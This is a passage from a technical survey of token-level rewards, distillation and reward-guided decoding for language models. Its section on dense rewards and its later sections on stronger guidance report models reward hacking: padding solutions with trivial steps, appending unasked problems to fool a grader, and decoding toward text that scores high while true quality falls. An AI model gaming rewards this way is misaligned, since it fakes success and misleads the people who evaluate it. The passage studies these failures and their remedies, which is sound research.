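Most of the disagreement between P2T's results and those of Singh and colleagues disappears after accounting for compute. P2T generates no continuations, so it avoids the extra compute that put the Monte-Carlo reward at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues compared methods by training steps, and by that measure Singh and colleagues also found a lead for their dense reward, though a much smaller one.

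Wu and colleagues report that P2T matched GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter of the steps, but each P2T step takes more computation. They measured this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model scoring every answer. By the usual rules of thumb, that scoring takes about three times as much computation as the update. If the update takes about 60% of GRPO's time, as it did in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, each P2T step would last nearly three times as long as a GRPO step, and most of the saving would be lost. The extra computation would matter less for a larger language model. It would explain P2T's higher final accuracy only if GRPO would have kept improving with more time.

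The reward models also differ in how much outside knowledge they add. The Monte-Carlo reward and the critics learn only from the model's own successes and failures. P2T's reward model has learned from other data which reasoning steps are sound, and training with it can teach the language model some of this. P2T's gain over GRPO therefore measures the combined value of this extra knowledge and finer credit. The training runs were also longer, at 500 to 1,000 steps, and used larger batches.

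The studies differ on one point, the effect of training with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model. In small trials with three seeds, Singh and colleagues found that using its scores as rewards made the language model stop putting its answers in the required box. Accuracy fell to about 4%, even when they added the reward for a correct answer. Using changes in its scores as credit, at a low weight, made no clear difference. With the same reward model, P2T raised accuracy from 48.0% to 52.4%.

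Several differences could account for this. Singh and colleagues used a much smaller language model and rebuilt the reward model's output layer. When they used changes in the reward model's scores, they cut answers at fixed positions instead of between steps. P2T also turns the scores into credit differently and applies a small KL penalty. Neither study compared P2T with GRPO on the same budget, so whether P2T would do better is unknown.

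### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation gets its token rewards from a teacher, usually a larger or more specialised language model. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer. The teacher then reads that answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The reward is

reward = log P_teacher(token | prefix) − log P_student(token | prefix)

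Suppose the student writes "in 1847." at the end of the treaty sentence, as three tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 1847 | 0.26 | 0.02 | −2.56 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.03 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the false year. The full stop gets almost none, because the teacher also assigns a high probability to a full stop after "in 1847". If the student had written 1848, which has a probability of 0.705 under the student and 0.97 under the teacher, the reward would have been +0.32.

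The reward, averaged over the tokens the student samples, is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it is highest when the two models agree. The method is also a special case of the usual training objective, with β = 1 and the log-ratio between the teacher and the reference model as the reward, because the reference model then cancels out. In principle, each token's credit should include later rewards, because the token changes the prefix for every token after it, but a common simplification is to use only the token's own reward.

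On-policy distillation takes little compute because the teacher scores text the student has already written instead of generating its own. A language model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text in one pass, whereas generating the text takes one pass per token. Distillation needs no sampled continuations, human labels, separate reward model or program to check answers, and it can score an unfinished answer as easily as a complete one. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and comparing them with the student's is straightforward only if both models split text into the same tokens.

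On-policy distillation also trains the student to continue from its own mistakes, because the teacher scores text that the student wrote. In the older approach, the student copies answers written by the teacher, which seldom include those mistakes. However, the teacher's predictions may be less reliable after mistakes that it would rarely have made itself.

The reward does not measure whether the answer is right. Suppose a treaty dates from 1848, but the teacher gives 1847 a probability of 0.90 and 1848 only 0.05. The reward is then +1.24 for the wrong year and −2.65 for the right one. The student also loses reward for using a correct method that the teacher would rarely use. Giving the teacher more information does not remove this limitation, as the CoCA experiment showed with a rubric in the teacher's prompt. Even perfect training would only reproduce the teacher, so the student needs some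 other signal to surpass it, such as a check of the final answer.

### How models exploit dense rewards

A dense reward gives a model more scores to raise, and some of them may be easier to raise by changing the form of an answer than by solving the problem. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) document three ways this happened when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process reward models that judge each step of a solution and then the whole solution.

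**Appending another problem.** One problem asked how many minutes a walk would take. The model answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, which the problem hadn't asked for. The multiplication was correct, and the reward model gave the whole text the maximum score of 1.0. When the reward was the verdict alone, two of the three reward models gave nearly every answer full marks within 50 to 100 training steps, and the third did so after about 400. Accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

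Three format rules stopped this. A response had to contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer, and breaking any rule reduced the reward to zero. With these rules, the best reward model led to an average accuracy of 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% when a program checked answers against the known solutions.

**Padding with extra steps.** Another version of the reward gave partial credit for correct steps:

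reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

A solution with five steps, three of them correct, and a wrong final answer earns a reward of 0.24. Adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises the reward to 0.37 without correcting any errors. During training, the number of steps grew steadily. The model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early on. Later it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer because it split simple conversions into several steps each. This version of the reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four that the researchers compared.

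A third version divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, but a solution written as a single step could earn 1.0 at once. The model learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of step markers.

The best results came from setting the credit to zero for any step that the reward model had marked wrong in a correct solution or correct in a failed one. This gave 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% when every token got the credit of the final verdict. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also led to padding, because the reward model found few of the errors in very long solutions. Rahman and colleagues mention such penalties for both this method and the one that divided by the number of steps, but don't specify them.

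Padding and merging both work because the reward depends on how the model divides up its solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives another common formula, in which a step's reward is the log of the probability that it is correct. This reward is never positive, so summing it over the steps favours solutions with fewer steps. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct add up to −0.51, and 20 such steps to −1.03. Rewarding each step by the change in value avoids this problem, because the total over a whole answer does not depend on the number of steps.

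No choice of formula helps if the reward model's scores are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a reward model which favours plausible steps over valid ones can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Format rules cannot catch this, because a plausible but invalid solution still follows them.

Rewards for the final answer alone have loopholes too. Singh and colleagues' usual answer checker accepted the last number in the text if the model had not boxed its answer. Some models trained with plain GRPO, and some trained on selected problems, gradually stopped boxing their answers. Accepting only boxed answers almost eliminated this behaviour without reducing accuracy.

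## Steering a frozen model one token at a time

Token-level rewards can also steer a frozen reference model as it generates text, an approach called reward-guided decoding. It suits developers who can't afford to train a large model.

### The decoding rule

For each candidate token v, the software adds a reward to the log of the reference model's probability:

score(v) = log π_ref(v | prefix) + r(prefix + v) / β

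It then applies the softmax to the scores and samples a token. Here r(prefix + v) is the reward for the text so far with v added, and 1/β is the guidance strength.

Suppose the treaty answer has reached "signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in". The right year gets a reward of 1.2, a wrong year gets 0.2, and β is 0.5.

| Candidate | Reference probability | Log of probability | Reward / β | Score | New probability |
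|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1848 | 0.705 | −0.35 | 2.4 | 2.05 | 0.946 |
| 1847 | 0.260 | −1.35 | 0.4 | −0.95 | 0.047 |
| 1846 | 0.035 | −3.35 | 0.4 | −2.95 | 0.006 |

The chance of a false year falls from about 30% to about 5%. Some versions always take the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Many score only the reference model's most likely tokens, often the top ten, because each extra candidate needs another run of the reward model.

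Adding the same amount to every candidate's reward changes nothing, so only the differences between rewards matter. If r were the value V of each prefix, this rule would reproduce the optimal model exactly. Computing the true value is infeasible for real text, so the main question for any steering method is how to score unfinished text.

### Scoring an unfinished text

ARGS, a method from 2024, scores every prefix with an ordinary reward model, even though training on finished texts leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. Rashid and colleagues compared such a reward model with two people who picked the more promising of two summaries. Its choices matched theirs 80% of the time on complete summaries, but 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on summaries cut off at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, about what guessing would give. Each figure comes from only about ten pairs.

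Two other methods, RAD (reward-augmented decoding, 2023) and Controlled Decoding (2024), train a separate scorer to predict the finished text's score from a prefix, by minimising the squared error. RAD trains its scorer on texts from a preference dataset. Controlled Decoding uses the reference model's continuations of each prefix, so its scorer learns the average reward of what that model would write next. A new reference model therefore needs new continuations and a new scorer.

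Rashid and colleagues' method, PARGS, learns from comparisons instead. If people preferred one answer to another, PARGS assumes that the first ten tokens of the preferred answer are also better than the first ten of the rejected one, and likewise for every other length. It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these pairs of prefixes. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that an answer starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second, among the comparisons in the dataset.

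That probability depends on which answers happen to be in the dataset. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best answer to a prompt beats a second-best answer, which beats two poor ones. The best answer and the two poor ones share an opening. Answers with that opening win one comparison in three, so PARGS scores that opening 0.69 lower than the opening of the second-best answer, although only the shared opening can lead to the best answer.

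Their example against Controlled Decoding has two prefixes. The reference model continues the first to an answer worth 6 half the time and to one worth −6 otherwise. It always continues the second to an answer worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding prefers the second prefix and gives up the chance of a 6.

FaRMA, the method in the 2025 paper, scores a prefix by the best answer that could follow it, which gives 6 and 4. Searching every continuation is impossible, so training imposes a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

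V(prefix) = max over next tokens v of V(prefix + v)

If this condition holds at every position, a prefix has the same score as the best finished text that begins with it. Training alternates between the usual loss on finished answers and a squared penalty for violating the condition.

Under the usual training objective, the value of a prefix depends on the reference model, although Rashid and colleagues argue that its score should not. With β at 1, the two prefixes have values of 5.3 and 4, so FaRMA ranks them correctly. With β above about 3, the second prefix has the higher value, so Controlled Decoding ranks them correctly instead. An average is therefore the better target when guidance is weak, and a maximum is better when it is strong. The maximum also gives full credit for continuations that the reference model would almost never write.

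The FaRMA experiments compared these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate reward model graded the results:

| Method | How it scores a prefix | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | Average over the reference model's continuations | 1.15 |
| ARGS | Whole-text reward model applied to the prefix | 1.46 |
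| PARGS | Wins and losses of answers with that opening | 1.56 |
| FaRMA | Best possible continuation | 2.05 |
| PPO (trained model) | – | 2.05 |
| DPO (trained model) | – | 2.08 |

The standard errors are between 0.14 and 0.19, so ARGS and PARGS are too close to tell apart. FaRMA leads more clearly and matches the trained models. In the 2024 tests, training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, but on dialogue PARGS averaged −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, a difference that could be due to chance.

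### A reward model that scores every next token at once

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid the problem of scoring prefixes by changing the form of the reward. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and its score for an answer is the log-probability that it gives that answer:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(token | prefix)

Each term in the sum is a token reward. Training uses ordinary comparisons of finished answers, so the reward model has to learn which tokens account for each preference. The sum is multiplied by a constant and used in the Bradley–Terry loss. In one example, a reward model trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind", and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

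The decoding rule then becomes a product of two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1:

π(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) × π_r(v | prefix)^(1/β)

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token in one pass, so one pass of each model is enough to choose from the whole vocabulary rather than a shortlist.

The autoregressive reward model learns without a reference model, unlike a model trained with DPO, so a developer can later pair it with different reference models that split text into the same tokens as it does. Training it took about 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

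Xu and colleagues also prove that this form of reward can represent any preference over finished texts. Two rewards have the same optimal model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For any reward r, the log of the sum of exp(r) over all answers is such an amount. Subtracting it from r gives the log of a probability distribution, which some autoregressive reward model can produce.

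For the main comparison, they steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 judged the answers to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness:

| GenARM against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Transfer Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| DPO (trained model) | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

Transfer Q generates a continuation for each of ten candidate tokens and keeps the candidate whose continuation scores best. To save time, the version tested here generated only 20 tokens of each continuation, so its reward model was still scoring unfinished text. CARDS generates short segments and keeps those that score well. GenARM clearly beat ARGS, Transfer Q and CARDS. Its 3-point lead over DPO could easily be chance with 300 prompts, but matching a trained model is notable because ARGS won only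 24% of its comparisons with DPO.

### A small reward model guiding a large model

A frozen model can be much larger than the reward model that steers it. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the guided models with versions that other researchers had trained with DPO. Each model's answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 were compared head to head with those of the unguided 7-billion-parameter model.

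GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it used a small reward model to achieve more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training, without training the large model. When answers were compared with GPT-4's instead, the share was over 60% after correcting for answer length and 50% without the correction.

ARGS performed worse at every size. With its usual reward weight of 1.5, it produced gibberish, so the researchers reduced the weight to 0.4.

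The comparison with best-of-16, which writes 16 complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, was less one-sided. GenARM won when the two methods' answers were compared directly. When each method was compared against GPT-4, best-of-16 scored higher after the correction for length, partly because its answers were shorter. Best-of-16 also requires the large model to generate 16 times as much text.

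### Several rewards at once

With a separate reward model for each aim, a user can set the balance when making a request. Each reward model i gets a weight αᵢ:

π(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) × Π πᵢ(v | prefix)^(αᵢ/β)

Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. One test question was how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with the two reward models weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. Over 500 prompts and a range of weights, GenARM's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were about as good as those from reinforcement learning, which needs a new training run for each set of weights.

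One drawback of separate reward models is that each must run at every token. Another is that equal weights do not necessarily give them equal influence, because the models are trained independently and their scores may differ in scale. In these experiments, the researchers varied the exponent on the helpfulness model from 0 to 1 and the exponent on the harmlessness model from 5 to 0.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the set of reward models with a single one that takes the user's weights as input. A small matrix inside each adapted layer changes with the weights, while the other parameters stay fixed. Each training step draws random weights, computes a loss for each aim and minimises the weighted sum, so the reward model learns how the aims trade off.

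The researchers graded the answers with existing reward models and compared methods on two measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region covered by the best combinations of rewards that a method can reach. The mean inner product is higher when rewards are large for the aims the user weighted most. With Alpaca-7B as the frozen model, PARM reached a hypervolume of 113.4, compared with 99.3 for GenARM, and a mean inner product of 2.59, compared with 0.80. It also beat GenARM on both measures when the same 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 65-billion-parameter language model.

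Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM's separate parameters for shared and aim-specific features can become entangled. Their reward model instead computes one set of features for all aims, then scales and shifts them according to the user's weights. They also add a loss for the overall preference that the weights imply.

| Frozen model | Measure | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
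| Alpaca-7B | Hypervolume | 97.7 | 109.0 | 129.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | Mean inner product | 1.78 | 2.75 | 3.58 |
| Alpaca-65B | Hypervolume | 111.7 | 120.9 | 131.8 |
| Alpaca-65B | Mean inner product | 1.99 | 3.52 | 3.76 |

Most of UniARM's gain on the 7-billion-parameter model comes from the new design, since hypervolume was already 123.5 without the extra loss. The gain is smaller on the 65-billion-parameter model, especially in how closely the answers follow the weights.

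GenARM's mean inner product on Alpaca-7B is 1.78 here but 0.80 in the PARM experiments, although both used the same dataset and frozen model. The size of PARM's advantage evidently depends a good deal on the set-up, such as the maximum answer length, which was 1,024 tokens in one case and 512 in the other. UniARM learned from labels supplied by existing reward models, so its scores may partly reflect agreement with that kind of grader, and human judgements would be a stronger test.

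### What each token costs

The methods differ most in the number of model runs they need per token. The table gives these numbers and two sets of timings. Xu and colleagues timed 128 tokens with two 7-billion-parameter models, and Rashid and colleagues timed 100 short summaries with two 1-billion-parameter models in the FaRMA tests.

| Method | Reference model runs per token | Reward model runs per token | Seconds for 128 tokens | Minutes for 100 summaries |
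|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, no steering | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |
| GenARM | 1 | 1 | 7.3 | – |
| FaRMA | 1 | 1 | – | 5 |
| ARGS | 1 | 10 | 7.7 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1 | 10 | – | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1 | 10 | – | 29 |
| CARDS | several | fewer than 1 | 87.1 | 17 |
| Transfer Q | about 200 | 10 | 130.5 | – |

GenARM took about 0.06 seconds per token and Transfer Q about 1 second. Transfer Q is slower because it generates 20 further tokens for each of its ten candidates, then discards them.

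The two sets of timings differ for ARGS. In one, it was almost as fast as GenARM; in the other, it took more than six times as long as FaRMA. A likely reason is that software can score the ten candidates in parallel or one after another. Both methods require ten reward-model runs per token.

A small reward model reduces this extra computation. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates with DeBERTa-v3-large, which has a few hundred million parameters, adds 4.3 times the computation of GPT-2 large but only 0.47 times that of Llama 2 7B. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the computation of the reference model. By the same reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive reward model adds roughly a tenth to the computation needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

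Steering toward several aims requires more reward-model runs unless one reward model handles them all. With three aims and 7-billion-parameter reward models guiding a 13-billion-parameter frozen model, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7. The saving was proportionally smaller when 1.1-billion-parameter reward models guided a 7-billion-parameter frozen model, because the frozen model accounted for most of the time. In that setup, GenARM took 48 seconds to generate 512 tokens and PARM took 39.

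Even the form of steering that needs the least compute uses more per request than a trained model does, so training uses less compute overall once enough requests share the same aims.

### Where the sampler departs from the theorem

GenARM's proof concerns the probabilities of whole texts. It guarantees that a suitable reward model exists for which the optimal model is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × π_r(y | x)^(1/β)

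To sample from this distribution exactly, the software would have to compute the product for every possible text and rescale once at the end. GenARM instead rescales at every token, which generally gives a different distribution.

The two-token example shows the difference. The reference model gives a and b equal probability, and the matching autoregressive reward model has the same probabilities as the optimal model for β = 1. In both of these models, the first token is a with probability 0.607. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.881, and after b, each token has probability 0.5.

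With β at 0.5, the sampler squares these probabilities. For the first token, 0.607² is 0.368 and 0.393² is 0.155, so the sampler writes "a" 70% of the time. The exact optimal model writes "a" first 79% of the time.

| Text | Reward | Exact probability | Token-by-token sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.776 | 0.692 |
| ab | 0 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| ba | 1 | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| bb | 1 | 0.105 | 0.148 |
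| Average reward | – | 1.76 | 1.68 |

The sampler errs only at the first token, because it ignores what each choice makes possible later. After a, the second-token weights before rescaling are 0.5 × 0.881² and 0.5 × 0.119², which total 0.395. After b, both weights are 0.5 × 0.5², which total 0.25. The total after a is larger because a can continue to aa, the best text. Rescaling makes both totals 1, which removes this advantage.

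Restoring the totals gives the right answer. Multiplying 0.368 by 0.395 gives 0.145, and multiplying 0.155 by 0.25 gives 0.039. The first product is 79% of their sum.

The reward model's probability for a first token includes some look-ahead: a gets 0.607 partly because it can lead to aa. That look-ahead is correct for β = 1 and a reference model that gives all texts the same probability. Squaring the probability afterwards does not recompute the look-ahead for β = 0.5. The sampler is exact in this example at β = 1, but with a realistic reference model it would generally be inexact even at β = 1.

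Strong guidance can turn this small error into a large one. Suppose ba and bb have rewards of 1.5 instead of 1, and β is 0.1. The best text is still aa, and the exact model chooses a as the first token 99% of the time. The reward model gives b a slightly higher probability than a, 0.517, because both texts that begin with b have fairly high rewards. Raising the probabilities to the tenth power magnifies that difference, so the sampler chooses a as the first token only 34% of the time.

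*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) proves that, for this kind of decoding in general, exact sampling needs a "future correction" at each token to account for the rewards of everything that could follow. Leaving it out is harmless only at the last token. Computing the correction exactly is as hard as computing Z(x).

PARGS has a related problem. Rashid and colleagues prove that it samples each token with probability proportional to the optimal policy for texts that end at that token, divided by the optimal policy for texts that end one token earlier. These two policies come from separate objectives and generally disagree about the same prefix, so PARGS does not match any single model that reinforcement learning would produce. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch in exchange for a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the length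 of the text.

PARM and UniARM improve the reward model but keep GenARM's sampler, so the missing look-ahead affects them as well.

### Restoring the look-ahead

Sequential Monte Carlo, a general sampling method, can correct the error by writing many drafts in parallel. After each token, the software gives every draft a weight, then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low weights. In the two-token example, 70% of the drafts begin with "a". Giving these a weight of 0.395 and the rest 0.25 raises their share to 79%. With enough drafts, the finished texts follow the exact distribution.

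Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, add an explicit estimate of the look-ahead. Their method generates several continuations of a prefix, multiplies the reward factors along each one, and averages the products. They prove that the exact look-ahead gives the intermediate weights with the smallest squared error from the final weights.

Estimating future rewards for every draft would be slow, so the main pass uses only the rewards collected so far. When copying has left duplicates of a poor draft, the software rewrites the last part of a duplicate, estimates the future rewards of both versions, and uses the estimates to decide whether to accept the new one.

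With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of HumanEval's programming problems and 78.4% of MATH500's mathematics problems, and it consistently beat models trained with GRPO. These scores measure the whole system, including the benefit of keeping many drafts, so they do not show how much the look-ahead contributes.

Two other experiments suggest that ignoring the look-ahead often does little harm. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies a model's answer probabilities from several lines of reasoning and rescales the product at each token, as GenARM does. Correcting this rescaling with weighted drafts mostly changed the wording of the answers and had little effect on how well the model did the task.

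The second experiment directly compares steering with reinforcement learning. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) try to imitate a model trained on a new reward by adding up, at each token, the weighted log-ratios of several models trained on different rewards. They describe the token-by-token decoder as an approximation that matches the whole-text distribution only in special cases, such as when the totals before rescaling do not depend on what the model has written.

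When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, this decoder achieved most of the reward gained by training. Its errors were often no larger than the difference between two training runs. This is indirect evidence about the sampler, because the reward gain also depends on how well the log-ratios represent the new reward, and most of the language experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Still, it suggests that token-by-token steering can come close to a trained model even without look-ahead.

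## How stronger guidance changes the text

Anyone who steers a frozen model has to choose the guidance strength, 1/β. Moderate guidance usually improves the text, but too much can damage it in two ways:

- In over-steering, the text degenerates, and even the measured reward falls.
- In reward hacking, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality that people or independent judges see falls.

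Guidance strengths from different studies are not directly comparable, because the decoder multiplies the strength by the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the strength, so a strength of 1.5 can change the text slightly with one reward model and badly degrade it with another.

### When even the measured reward falls

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), a paper on image generators, notes that raising the strength never lowers the exact optimal model's average reward, because it gives high-reward outputs more relative probability. The same argument holds for text. If a decoder's average reward drops as the strength rises, the decoder doesn't match the optimal model, either because its scores for unfinished text are wrong or because it doesn't account for what each token makes possible later.

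The two-token example shows how ignoring later tokens can cause over-steering. Take the version in which aa has a reward of 2, ab has 0, and ba and bb each have 1.5. The table compares the exact optimal model with GenARM's token-by-token sampler:

| Guidance strength | Average reward, exact model | Average reward, sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
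| 10 | 1.99 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 1.56 |

Up to a strength of about 3, stronger guidance helps because the sampler writes ab less often. Beyond that, the effect of its reward model scoring b slightly higher than a as the first token outweighs this benefit, and the sampler writes aa, the best text, less and less often.

Stronger guidance can also lower the reward when the scores for unfinished text are poor. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, used Controlled Decoding to steer Llama3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The average reward dropped quickly as the guidance strength rose, even at low strengths. A different reward model prevented the collapse, but the best gain was only 0.06 points, and doubling the training data didn't help. With Qwen3-8B, the same method raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09.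 The researchers suspect that the scorer for the Llama model was trained on answers too different from those it scored in the test.

### When the reward rises and the quality falls

Wang and colleagues looked for reward hacking by steering Qwen3-8B with ARGS at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The model answered 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts at each strength, and the reward model that guided decoding also scored the answers. For 300 of the prompts, GPT-4 compared the steered answer with the unguided model's, rating both from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

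ARGS showed no sign of reward hacking at a strength of 0.5. At higher strengths, the average reward kept rising, which on its own would suggest that the strongest setting was best, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer to the ARGS answer in more than 60% of comparisons.

### Capping the reward

One remedy is to cap the reward for each token. Suppose the strength is 2 and two candidate tokens have rewards of 12 and 4. Without a cap, guidance multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by e¹⁶, or about 9 million, so the reference model's probabilities hardly matter. A cap of 5 changes the rewards to 5 and 4, and the factor drops to 7.4. With a cap of 2, both candidates get the same reward, so their relative odds depend only on the reference model's probabilities.

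Wang and colleagues tested caps of 5 and 2 in the ARGS experiment. Both lowered the average reward, but at the higher strengths GPT-4 judged the answers more favourably than those from uncapped ARGS. With the cap of 2, reward hacking did not appear even at these strengths. This fits their proof that if all rewards lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence from the reference model is at most proportional to B/β.

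However, capping the reward hides differences between good candidates. In a test on Reddit questions, a cap lowered Controlled Decoding's average from 3.10 to 2.96, but made almost no difference to ARGS.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best possible reward within a fixed range. They prove that it gives B to every answer whose original score is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold differs for each prompt and equals the steered model's average original score under this new reward.

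In one example, the reference model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user scores these answers 1 and 2 respectively. With those scores as rewards and a guidance strength of 1, the neutral answer appears 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises its share to 69%.

With only two answers, this is the same as tripling the strength. With many answers, a higher strength favours the most extreme scores, which are often the least reliable, while the threshold gives every sufficiently good answer the same reward.

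In practice, the researchers smooth the jump at the threshold because small errors in a score could otherwise flip the reward. On the Reddit questions, this raised the average original score from 3.10 to 3.37 for Controlled Decoding and from 3.26 to 3.40 for ARGS. Across their tests, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those from ordinary steering 66.8% of the time. Because that figure includes ties, two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

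### Why true quality can rise and then fall

The theory of reward hacking is clearest for best-of-n sampling, which chooses among n complete answers. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile in the reward model's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top tenth of answers are worthless texts that fool the reward model. As n grows, the results are:

| Answers sampled | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
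|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile of the chosen answer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Average true quality | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

A few samples help by weeding out bad answers. But with 32 samples, there is a 97% chance that at least one is a worthless text from the top tenth, and it will be selected because the reward model scores it highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value.

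Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe hacking, the rise followed by a fall, as inevitable, but that claim is stronger than the theorem, which also allows the other three patterns.

This rise and fall occurs in practice. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-n sampling with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. As n increased from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then declined, while the average reward kept rising. MMLU-Pro questions have known correct answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the decline.

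The theorem applies to choosing among whole answers and to the exact optimal model for whole texts, where 1/β is the strength of selection. The proof requires that a higher strength always shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards. Over-steering breaks that condition in practical token-by-token decoders such as ARGS, so the theorem does not cover them. The quality of ARGS's output can still rise and then fall as guidance gets stronger, but it could in principle change direction several times, so testing a few strengths may miss the best one.

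### Fluency, repetition, variety and length

Moderate guidance has little effect on repetition or coherence. Wang and colleagues measured diversity, which falls when an answer repeats phrases, and coherence, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. Both had values between 0.6 and 0.9. Ordinary ARGS and Controlled Decoding changed diversity by at most 0.03 and coherence by at most 0.02. However, the researchers had chosen guidance strengths to stay below the point where hacking or over-steering began.

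The clearest figures on how stronger guidance affects fluency come from masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), guidance pushes each prediction towards what the model would write with the instruction and away from what it would write without it. The paper uses GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the resulting text.

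On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5. For text with a required sentiment, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31 at that weight. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, depending on the task. The extra guidance did not improve control either. When the text had to include five given keywords, the success rate was 32% without guidance, 65% at a weight of 0.5 and 60% at a weight of 4.

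The number of positions steered affects the text, as does the strength of the steering. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) studies activation steering, which changes a model's internal state instead of directly changing its next-token probabilities. When researchers used this method to make Gemma 2 2B less toxic, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of positions steered.

Variety between answers tends to shrink as guidance gets stronger. One measure of this is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one dominates:

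H = −Σ P(v | prefix) · log P(v | prefix)

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* that as they raised the steering strength from 0.5 to 4, average entropy kept falling, meaning the model became more certain, but the quality of its answers often levelled off or declined. Steering too many tokens could also push entropy back up, because noisy rewards disturbed choices the model had been confident about.

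The effect on length is less clear. Hu and colleagues stopped every answer at 256 tokens, which would hide much of any increase. Whether answers get longer or shorter probably depends on what earns a high reward. In Wu and colleagues' training experiment, a heavier weight on relevance made answers about a third shorter, whereas a reward model that gives detailed answers higher scores would probably make them longer.

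### Steering only the uncertain tokens

If steering does harm where the model is already confident, it may be better not to steer those tokens. Hu and colleagues propose Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), which computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities before each token. If the entropy is above a threshold, a value model scores the ten most likely tokens and the decoder applies the usual rule. Otherwise, the decoder uses only the reference model.

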